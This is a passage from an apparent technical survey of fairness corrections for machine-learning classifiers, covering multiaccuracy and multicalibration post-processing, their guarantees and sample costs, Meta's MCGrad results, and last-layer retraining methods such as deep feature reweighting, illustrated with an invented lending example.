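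Haimovich and colleagues tested for overfitting in newer methods that aim for multicalibration, the stronger condition that scores match observed frequencies within every subgroup. As rounds were added, the error they measured kept falling on the training data, but on held-out data it fell and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets among the five they used. With the standard step size, held-out error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets of at most 2,000 examples, and around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. Each round fits 100 trees, so these round counts do not carry over to Multiaccuracy Boost. Their theory suggests that the number of rounds should grow with the cube root of the sample size, so a client would need eight times the data to justify twice the rounds.

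A simple remedy is to hold back part of the audit set. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that checks the loss on held-back data after every round and stops before it rises. If the first round raises the loss, the method returns the original model unchanged. After choosing the number of rounds, it refits the correction on all the data. The bank could do the same with its 4,000 borrowers.

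Meta's production results suggest that the rule usually works. The correction lowered the loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models on one internal platform. In live tests on 27 other models, it significantly beat Platt scaling, a simpler way to rescale scores, on 24. A small group could still do worse even when the overall loss improves.

### What "do no harm" guarantees

Kim and colleagues state the "do no harm" guarantee as a bound on a group's error rate. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population, and suppose the auditor tests for membership of S. If α is at most βγ, the corrected model f satisfies

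er_S(f; y) ≤ 3 · er_S(f₀; y) + 4β.

The factor of three arises because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the audit. Among the members of S whom the original model approved, the only mistakes are defaulters. The corrected model may refuse some of the repayers, whose scores are then at least 0.5 too low. The audit would detect this unless scores that are too high offset it, and only defaulters can have such scores. One defaulter can offset at most 1, which is enough to hide two wrongly refused repayers, so one original error can become three. The same reasoning applies to members the model refused, and the 4β accounts for the bias that the audit tolerates in the two parts. The argument requires the client to audit approvals and refusals separately, which is another reason for the split.

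In the face experiment on LFW+a, the correction raised men's error rate from 0.7% to 3.2%. This is within the guaranteed bound only because the bound adds 4β to three times the original rate, which is 2.1%. Because men made up 79% of the faces, the remaining 1.1 points fit within 4β for any α above about 0.002. At α = 0.01, the bound would allow an error rate of 7.2%.

On 6,880 test faces, the corrected classifier made about 136 more mistakes on men and about 170 fewer on women than the original. That may be a good trade-off, since women had a much higher error rate. But men's error rate more than quadrupled, although Kim and colleagues write that the correction does not significantly affect groups that were already accurate.

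The theorem also requires the auditor to be able to test for men, which is doubtful in this experiment. The classifier's task was to decide whether a face was a man's or a woman's, so an auditor that could test for men could already do that task itself.

Similarly, the bank's auditor can test for thin files, so the guarantee covers people who have them, but not group B as a whole, because the files do not record group membership. Even with a group label, the bound would be weak for small groups. With α at 0.01 and a group making up 5% of the population, β is 0.2, and the 4β term alone allows an error rate of 80%. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in error in practice.

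The guarantee also covers only error rates, so it doesn't protect individual applicants. A group's error rate can stay the same while the model starts refusing some applicants it used to approve correctly and approving others in their place.

### The income and disease experiments

Kim and colleagues also tried the method on two tables of personal data. In both, they removed the group features, used a neural network with two hidden layers as the original model, and audited it with regression trees of depth five. They drew the audit set from the same population as the training data. For comparison, they trained a separate neural network for each group on the audit data, which requires group labels.

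The first dataset, Adult, contains 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The experiment used 27,145 people to train the original model, 3,017 others to correct it and the remaining 15,060 to test it.

| Adult income | Share of people | Original error | Error after correction | Error with separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 62.9% | 24.9% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
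| White women | 27.4% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Black men | 4.9% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| Black women | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 19.3% | 14.7% | 19.7% |

The 2018 paper gives the Black share as 90.3% and the White share as 9.7%. These figures are swapped, as the four smaller groups show, and the 2019 version corrects them.

Every group's error rate fell. The gap between men and women narrowed from 14.9 points to 11.1, and the gap between White and Black people from 9.8 to 5.6. But White men, who are the majority, also had the most errors, and they account for more than four in five of the corrected mistakes. Among the roughly 720 Black women in the test set, the correction removed about two mistakes, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can lower overall error without labels, but it does little to show that the method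 helps a minority for which the model performs poorly.

The disease experiment comes closer to that question. Kim and colleagues took data on 40,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 60 measured traits for each person. They simulated a disease using a different formula for each of four groups defined by age and gender, from a linear rule for older women to a sixth-degree polynomial for younger men. They trained the original model on 32,000 people and used 4,000 for the audit.

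| UK Biobank, invented disease | Share of people | Original error | Error after correction | Error with separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 15.0% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 37.6% |
| Older men | 19.7% | 10.9% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| Younger women | 24.6% | 24.9% | 22.7% | 29.3% |
| Younger men | 40.7% | 12.8% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 18.9% | 16.0% | 19.5% |

Older women were the smallest group and had the highest error rate, although their disease followed the simplest rule. The correction cut their error rate by 10.3 points, and they account for about half of the overall improvement. The gap between older women and older men, the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, fell from 25.9 points to 17.5. The gap between women and men fell from 17.2 to 13.4, and the gap between old and young fell from 4.6 to 0.7.

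After the correction, however, the model was still wrong about more than a quarter of older women. The setting was also favourable, because the researchers built the differences between groups into the data. The 60 bodily traits may also well reveal someone's age and gender, whereas a loan file may reveal much less about race.

The separate models were a weak comparison. Each was trained only on its own group's share of the audit set, about 145 Black women in the income data and 600 older women in the disease data. An error rate of 37.6% on a linear rule suggests that a neural network was a poor choice for so few people. Beating these models shows that building on an existing model is better than starting again with little data, but not that group labels are useless, since a client could also use labels to correct the existing model.

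### How much of the gain comes from a weak starting model

In the income experiment, the correction may have worked largely by adding a better model to a mediocre one. The auditor had the same features as the original model and about a ninth as much data, from the same population, yet it removed almost a quarter of the errors. If the original model had learned all it could from its 27,145 examples, 3,017 more should not have made such a difference. Fifty small trees added together are also a strong prediction method on their own for this kind of data.

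Kim and colleagues concede that some of their findings may be due to "suboptimal training of our initial models", but they do not think this is the only factor. They suspect that models overfit more to some groups than to others during training, and leave the question to later work.

The most extensive later evidence supports the objection for tabular data. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran corrections for multicalibration more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models and five tabular datasets. They compared each result with a model trained on all the data, including the part the correction would have used. They measured calibration error, the mismatch between scores and observed frequencies, in the worst-served group. For simple neural networks, the corrections brought little or no improvement on four of the datasets. On the fifth,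 the HMDA mortgage records, the corrections lowered the error by 0.03 to 0.07. Models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, such as naive Bayes classifiers, improved much more.

Hansen and colleagues' results on MEPS, a health survey, show how a correction can replace the model it is meant to correct. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm produced the same accuracy, 83.5%, and the same calibration error from all six kinds of starting model. That raised the accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier from 71.4% but lowered that of a neural network from 86.4%. Hansen and colleagues allowed the correction to use up to 100% of the training data, so the selected version probably used all of it, leaving none to train the original model, and learned the predictions itself.

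Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, tested a simpler correction for multiaccuracy on 80 prediction tasks from American census surveys. It used group labels to add a fixed amount to each group's scores. The average of the percentage changes in accuracy and in the worst group's calibration ranged from 2.76% worse to 0.70% better. The calibration part of this measure is stricter than multiaccuracy requires, so the test is somewhat unfair. But if shifting whole groups achieves so little on this kind of data, the improvement on Adult probably came from the finer patterns the trees picked up, many of which may have had nothing to do with race or gender.

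The objection is weaker for images and text. Hansen and colleagues found that the algorithm from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six experiments on such data, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. The experiments used large networks, which are closer to what a face-analysis vendor might sell.

Why the correction works may not matter to a client with black-box access, who cannot retrain a weak model, but it affects how much the correction is likely to improve a vendor's model that is already good. The client can check how much the vendor's scores contribute by training boosted trees on the audit set alone and comparing them with the corrected model on people held out from both. If the two do equally well, the scores add little.

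## Adding calibration to the correction

A multiaccurate model can still give some members of a group scores that are too high and others scores that are too low, as long as the errors cancel. Suppose a group has four borrowers:

| Borrower | Score | Repaid? | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | No | +0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Yes | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | No | +0.1 |

The average residual is zero, so a test based on group membership finds nothing wrong. But half of the borrowers with a score of 0.9 repaid, and so did half of those with a score of 0.1. If each row stood for a hundred people, chance could not explain this. The scores would carry no information about who in this group repays, even though the bank uses them to approve or refuse people.

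Multiaccuracy Boost would find this error, because it audits approvals and refusals separately. It could still miss errors that cancel out among the approvals, for example if an error at a score of 0.6 offsets one at 0.9.

### Calibration and multicalibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay, and likewise for every other score. Calibrating the model above would give all four borrowers a score of 0.5. The bank would still be wrong about two of them, but it would no longer mistake an even chance of repayment for strong evidence.

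Calibration over the whole population can hide errors within groups. In this invented example, groups A and B are the same size, and half of each group receives each of two scores.

| Score | Share of A who repaid | Share of B who repaid | Share of everyone who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average: 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model is calibrated overall, and its average score is right for each group. Yet a score of 0.4 is too high for A and too low for B. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen class C. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error by adding up the mismatches at each score v. In the notation used for multiaccuracy, the condition is that for every c in C,

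Σᵥ | E[c(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (f(x) − y(x))] | ≤ ε,

where 1{f(x) = v} equals 1 for people with score v and 0 for everyone else. With the absolute value outside the sum, mismatches at different scores could cancel, and the condition would reduce to multiaccuracy. In the example, each cell holds a quarter of the population and is off by 0.1, so the sum is 0.05 for each group, while the multiaccuracy error is zero.

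Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts for two cities over ten days. In one city, the forecast is 80% every day and it rains on eight days. In the other, the forecast is 20% every day and it rains on two. Both forecasts are calibrated. If any forecast above one half counts as "rain", the prediction is "rain" every day in the wet city and "dry" every day in the other. The predictions are wrong on two days in each city, but the false positive rate is 100% in the wet city and zero in the dry one. Outside special cases, no model can be calibrated and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. A client who wants equal error rates therefore needs a different correction.

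### The standard procedure

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a range of scores where the model is off. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. The client divides the scores into bands of width λ, such as 0.1.
2. For each group in C and each band, the client compares the average score with the share whose correct answer is 1, ignoring bands that hold very few of the group's members.
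3. If no mismatch exceeds the tolerance α, the client stops.
4. Otherwise, the client takes the group and band with the largest mismatch, shifts the scores of everyone in it by that amount, and returns to step 2.

In the two-group example, four shifts of 0.1 complete the correction. With overlapping groups it takes longer, because one person may receive several shifts, and each shift can move people into a band where they create a new mismatch.

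The process must end because every shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Shifting a set of scores by its average mismatch d lowers the mean squared error in that set by d². If every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, and the client ignores bands with less than a share αλ of the group, each shift lowers the overall mean squared error by at least α³λγ. The error starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 1/(α³λγ) shifts, which is 50,000 when α and λ are 0.1 and γ is 0.2.

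The same argument shows that multicalibration need not make the scores less accurate, though *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it makes the model more complicated. But the argument assumes that the client knows the true averages. With a finite audit set, the corrections can overfit, as with Multiaccuracy Boost, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add random noise to the averages. Their bound on the sample size is log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), up to constants. For the 3.7 million combinations of four features considered earlier, with the same α and γ, this formula gives about 53 million people.

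The search also covers only groups in C. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for choosing these groups in advance. It proposes checking every subgroup in the data and withholding predictions where the check fails.

### Multiaccuracy plus overall calibration

Casacuberta and colleagues studied a less demanding condition called calibrated multiaccuracy. It still requires zero average residual on every test in C, but it requires calibration only over the whole population, not within each group.

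They compare the model's decisions with the best simple rule in C, where a rule outputs 1 to predict repayment and −1 to predict default. If the conditions hold exactly, they guarantee the following overall accuracy:

| Accuracy of the best rule in C | Guarantee from multiaccuracy | Guarantee with overall calibration added |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 85% | 70% | 85% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% |

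The last column can be proved as follows. A rule's correlation with the answers is E[c(x)(2y(x) − 1)], the share it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. Multiaccuracy lets us replace y with f, so the correlation equals E[c(x)(2f(x) − 1)], which is at most E|2f(x) − 1|. If the model is calibrated, E|2f(x) − 1| is the correlation between its own decisions and the answers, so no rule in C can do better than the model.

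This guarantee covers the population as a whole, so the improvement may not reach a small group. The two-group example satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy perfectly, yet the model still underestimates members of B who receive a score of 0.4.

For a client with black-box access, overall calibration is easy to add because it requires only scores and correct answers. Casacuberta and colleagues note that standard software can do it. Recalibrating changes the scores, so the client should audit them again.

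### How much data each condition takes

*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) gave the first proof that calibrated multiaccuracy takes less data than full multicalibration. The table applies the paper's formulas to a class of 3.7 million tests. It omits constants and some logarithmic factors, so only the comparisons between rows are informative.

| Condition | Sample needed | Error of 0.05 | Error of 0.01 |
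|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | log\|C\|/ε² | 6,000 | 150,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised scores | log\|C\|/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 | 7,800 | 250,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | log\|C\|/ε² + (log\|C\|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 13,300 | 680,000 |
| Multicalibration | log\|C\|/ε² + 1/ε³ | 14,000 | 1,150,000 |

At an error of 0.05, adding calibration with randomised scores takes about 30% more data than multiaccuracy alone, and multicalibration takes more than twice as much as multiaccuracy alone. The differences grow as the client asks for smaller errors.

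The saving is largest for a model that draws each score partly at random. Two identical applications could then receive different scores, which a bank would find hard to explain to an applicant. Lu and colleagues' method for fixed scores avoids this problem but can take exponential computing time, so for now it is a theoretical result.

Group labels would reduce the amount of data needed. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that for a small, fixed number of groups, the required sample size grows only with 1/ε². A bank that knew its borrowers' race and gender could check a handful of groups. Without those labels, it has to search a large class of feature combinations and hope that some match the groups it cares about. Calibration is a limited goal even with labels, because the simplest method behind the 1/ε² result achieves it by giving everyone with the same group memberships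 the same score, which does nothing to distinguish between those people.

### Which models the correction helped

Hansen and colleagues tested how much these corrections achieve in practice. They used the five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, each making up more than 0.5% of the data, and gave the multicalibration algorithms the group memberships. They compared these algorithms, which were Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure and a later family by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, with simpler methods that ignore groups. One of the simpler methods, isotonic regression, replaces scores with observed frequencies and keeps people in the same order, though it can create ties.

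On MEPS, the health survey, they found these calibration errors in the worst-served group:

| Starting model | Uncorrected | Hébert-Johnson | Haghtalab | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
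| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and neither multicalibration algorithm improved them by a statistically significant amount. The other three improved a lot with Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure, although on this dataset the procedure had largely replaced the original models. Isotonic regression improved naive Bayes almost as much but did not help the decision tree or the support vector machine.

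Larger models gained more, though sometimes isotonic regression helped them more than multicalibration did. For a language model that detects toxic comments, both multicalibration algorithms cut the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.032. For a network that classifies Amazon reviews, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure did best. Isotonic regression cut the worst group's error from 0.094 to 0.078, and their procedure cut it to 0.047 but lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%. These results support Hansen and colleagues' recommendation to try the simpler method, isotonic regression, first.

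They also found that the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings. They chose the settings by measuring the worst group's error on held-out data, which a client without group labels could not do.

### Results from Meta

Tax and colleagues reached more favourable conclusions with MCGrad, the method Meta uses. MCGrad fits boosted trees to both the features and the current score, so a tree can isolate people who have certain features and whose scores fall within a certain range. The client specifies which features matter but does not have to list any groups. Tax and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define such groups.

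On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, measured over a large collection of automatically generated groups. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10% and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure by 1%. On short lists of groups defined by characteristics such as race, gender and age, MCGrad reduced the error by 54%, isotonic regression by 16% and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure by 36%. Tax and colleagues conclude that isotonic regression is not a good substitute for multicalibration and that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, contradicting Hansen and colleagues on both points.

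The choice of starting model and the amount of data probably explain part of the disagreement. Tax and colleagues corrected only logistic regressions, which boosted trees can often outperform. Their largest improvement was 93%, on a census dataset of 3.2 million people. The improvement was 4% on a credit-card default dataset of 30,000 people and 3% on MEPS, which had 11,079.

Their measure also differs in that it divides each group's mismatch by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, took this adjustment from theoretical work by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, and found that the measure becomes noisy without it. But the adjustment also makes the same mismatch count for more in a larger dataset. The bank, with 4,000 borrowers, should expect results closer to those on the small datasets.

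Tax and colleagues repeated their evaluation in production on 65 models in a second period. The correction lowered the loss for 80% of them, compared with 89% in the first period. In the worst tenth of cases, the loss rose by at least 1.75%. They examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. The correction could also raise the loss for a client whose audit set does not resemble its future applicants.

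None of this tests what happens when group labels are missing. On the short lists, MCGrad received the features that define the groups, though not the groups themselves. The production figures describe overall performance, not results for demographic groups.

### When the correct answers are incomplete

All these methods need an audit set with correct answers, which some clients do not have. For example, a health plan may know which members have been diagnosed with a disease but not which of the others have it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to correct a model in such cases.

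For a given group and score band, the client needs the share of all members who are in the band and have the disease, and the share the model predicts. The predicted share requires only scores. The actual share equals the overall rate of the disease times the share of patients who fall in the band, so a sample of confirmed patients is enough. Suppose 30% of members have the disease and 20% of confirmed patients are in the band. Then 6% of all members are in the band and ill. If the band contains 10% of members, with an average score of 0.5, the model predicts only 5%, and the scores in the band should average 0.6 instead.

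The calculation requires the correct overall rate. If the plan believed the rate was 25%, it would find no mismatch. The confirmed patients must also be a random sample of everyone with the disease, which is a serious problem for fairness. If doctors miss the disease more often in this group, so that only 15% of confirmed patients come from the band, the estimate falls to 4.5% and the plan would lower scores that were already too low.

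Futami and Ishida also cover clients that have no individual answers, only two samples with different, known rates of the disease, and clients that have only positive cases, each with a probability attached. In experiments on four tabular datasets, their estimates were mostly close to those computed from full answers. The estimates were less reliable with the attached probabilities, which came from a separate model and carried over its errors. The correction often helped models trained on incomplete answers, which were worse calibrated to begin with, but it did not always help models trained on full answers, which matches Hansen and colleagues' results. It also improved calibration for large image and text models without a large loss of accuracy, although Platt scaling often did about as well.

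Futami and Ishida created the incomplete data by withholding answers from complete datasets, so the confirmed cases were a random sample. Their experiments therefore do not show how the method performs when some groups are diagnosed less often than others.

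## Retraining the final layers with full access to the model

A bank that built its own classifier, or a vendor acting on a client's complaint, can change the model itself. Retraining a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation, but retraining only the final layers takes less.

Most neural network classifiers work in two stages. All the layers except the last turn the input x into a list of numbers z, called features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a score:

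f(x) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Fitting a new w and b to stored features is ordinary logistic regression, which takes minutes. This step requires white-box access, because a client who sees only the score cannot recover z.

### Why a biased model may already have the right features

Suppose a classifier uses two features to decide whether someone in a photograph is blond. The first is 1 for light hair, and the second is 1 for a face that looks like a woman's. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, about 94% of the blond people are women, so gender helps to predict hair colour. With weights of 2 on hair and 3 on gender and a constant of −3.5, a blond woman scores 0.82, but a blond man is wrongly given 0.18. Changing the weights to 4 and 0 and the constant to −2 corrects this without changing the features. Both blond people then score 0.88, and anyone without light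 hair scores 0.12.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether real networks are like this. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which landbirds usually appear over land and waterbirds over water. A network trained on images whose background matched the bird 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of only 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the test images had plain grey backgrounds. A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, which reached 95.5%.

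These networks were first trained on a large general collection of photographs, which may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on images with an easy digit stacked above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the lower picture's class in training, the networks relied on the digit and got every image in their worst group wrong. A logistic regression on the same features could still identify the lower picture accurately if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less accurate at telling cars from trucks, the hardest pair.

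So a network's earlier layers can discard information needed to classify a minority group correctly. To address this, *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fits the new classifier to features selected from every layer, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues called their repair deep feature reweighting. Groups in this literature combine an attribute with the correct answer, so CelebA has four: blond women, blond men, and women and men who are not blond. For the invented bank, worst-group accuracy in this sense would be 74%, the share of group B's repayers whom the model approves. The method works as follows:

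1. The developer trains the whole network in the usual way, without group labels.
2. From held-out data with group labels, the developer keeps everyone in the smallest group and draws the same number at random from each of the others.
3. The developer freezes the features, discards the final layer and fits a new one to this balanced sample, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
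4. The developer repeats this with ten random samples and averages the weights.

In the balanced sample, half of the blond people are men, so gender no longer predicts hair colour and using it would not improve the regression's predictions. The data must be new to the network. A network usually fits its training examples almost perfectly, including those from the minority, so its errors on them would not reveal that the old weights rely on gender.

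Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and networks tend to associate words such as "never" with contradiction. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as Black, female or Muslim.

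| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose substantially on every dataset, while overall accuracy fell by up to 4.9 points. The balanced sample can be small. CelebA's standard validation set has 182 blond men, so taking 182 faces from each of the four groups gives 728 in all, but someone must first find and label the blond men.

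### Fitting the new layer without group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, balanced the held-out data by correct answer instead of by group, which can indirectly help a small group. In CelebA's training set, blond men are 0.9% of all faces but 5.7% of blond faces, so giving blond and non-blond people equal shares raises blond men's share to about 2.9%.

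The researchers also proposed selective last-layer finetuning, or SELF. The developer compares the finished network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most. The developer then obtains correct answers for those examples and finetunes the final layer on them. Networks tend to learn simple majority patterns first, so the two should disagree more often about people who don't fit those patterns.

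| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels used for | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced by answer | Nothing | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Retraining, unbalanced | Nothing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Retraining, balanced by answer | Nothing | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | Settings | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
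| Deep feature reweighting | Fitting and settings | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

These figures come from LaBonte and colleagues' own runs, which merged CivilComments' identities into one attribute, so the CivilComments figures are not comparable with Kirichenko and colleagues'. Balancing by answer made a large difference on CelebA and CivilComments, where one answer is rare, and no difference on MultiNLI, where the three answers were already equally common. The Waterbirds results overstate how well every kind of retraining works, because the validation images show each kind of bird equally often over land and water.

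SELF came within about three points of deep feature reweighting on all four datasets, using fewer than 3% of the held-out class labels. It is less clear how much selecting examples by disagreement contributed. When LaBonte and colleagues adjusted the final layer on randomly chosen examples instead, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 80.2% on CelebA and 80.5% on CivilComments. Random selection trailed SELF by more than four points only on MultiNLI, where it reached 65.0%.

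Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, kept all the held-out examples and weighted them instead. The developer trains the network on 80% of the training data and refits the final layer on the other 20%, giving example i a weight proportional to

β · exp(−γpᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the original model assigned to the correct answer, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples with that answer, and γ controls how much the model's mistakes count. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

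Take two borrowers who both repaid. The bank's model gave one a score of 0.9 and approved the loan, and gave the other 0.2 and refused it. They share the same β, so only the exponential matters:

| γ | Weight of the borrower approved at 0.9 | Weight of the borrower refused at 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.45 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.00012 | 0.14 | about 1,100 |

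In Waterbirds, birds over the wrong background make up 5% of the training images. With γ at 4.4, they received 46% of the total weight, although the method had no information about backgrounds.

The weights are riskier for lending, where a low pᵢ may only mean bad luck. Suppose 100 identical applicants all have a score of 0.8, and 80 of them repay, so the score is exactly right. With γ at 4, the repayers' weights add up to 3.3 and the defaulters' to 9.0, even ignoring β. Repayers then make up only 27% of the total weight, so the new layer would tend to refuse all 100 applicants. The penalty limits the damage, but most tests of the method used photographs or text, where luck matters much less.

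Choosing weights is also harder than counting examples. The usual weight for a rare class is the ratio of the class sizes, so a class that makes up 20% of the data gets a weight of 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that this is too small when the final layer has many features relative to the data. For d features, n examples and a rare class with share π, they derived the weight that gives both classes the same error rate:

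(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ), where δ = d/n.

If a class makes up 20% of the data (π = 0.2) and there is one feature for every five examples (δ = 0.2), a weight of 7 equalises the errors. No weight can equalise them if δ is larger than 2π, so a class that makes up 5% of the data needs more than ten examples per feature. The derivation assumes normally distributed features and squared error, but in the researchers' tests on CelebA, the best weight also grew as data became scarcer.

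### Why retraining works

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a gain they called a "free lunch". They trained a network on 95% of a dataset and retrained its final layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 percentage points higher than when they trained on all the data at once. They could not explain the gain, because minority groups were just as rare in the 5% as in the 95%.

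Two of the same researchers returned to the puzzle in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). Their initial hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all examples in the same class toward a single average. The majority group would dominate that average and bias the final layer. Features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a layer fitted to them might find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which in some settings is the best boundary for the worst-performing group.

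The evidence went against each part of this. Hill and colleagues measured the spread of features within each class relative to the spread between classes. This ratio should fall to zero under collapse, but it did not on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. The refitted layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin was also a poor predictor of its accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

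They then varied the group ratio, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples in each class. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data fixed and the classes balanced. For a fair comparison, they also gave the held-out data to the network trained in one stage.

Retraining produced significant gains only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A layer refitted at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training at that ratio. Across the ratios, the average correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. The image experiments showed the same pattern when repeated with a different kind of network.

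With the datasets' natural group ratios and no class balancing, retraining never clearly beat ordinary training. Hill and colleagues therefore attribute most of the "free lunch" to a weak comparison. The earlier study had balanced the classes by sampling rare ones more often, which can badly damage a whole network on CelebA and CivilComments but does not harm a single retrained layer. On Waterbirds, they attribute the gain to the better-balanced validation images. Automatic feature reweighting fits the same explanation because its weights effectively make the held-out data more balanced. With γ = 0, it is the same as class-balanced retraining.

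Retraining thus takes little compute to make use of better-balanced data, but a developer without group labels still has to find a way to balance the data. Hill and colleagues expect such methods, at best, to roughly match deep feature reweighting, which balances the groups exactly. Exact balance is not always ideal, however. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of group-labelled data to find the best weight for each example without a group label, and the resulting weights were not equal across groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI to 78.5%, compared with 74.7% for deep feature reweighting, but did slightly worse than deep feature reweighting on CelebA.

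### Group labels in the choice of settings

SELF requires choosing how many examples to select, and automatic feature reweighting requires choosing γ and a penalty. In both studies, the researchers tried many values and kept those with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which they could calculate only with group labels. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirichenko and colleagues had already noted that virtually all methods in the field tune their settings this way, and they advised anyone who has group labels to use them for fitting too. Qiao and colleagues' comparison lists SELF as using no group labels, but LaBonte and colleagues state that it uses them to choose settings. They also found that SELF still performed well with only 1% of those labels, which is more than the bank has.

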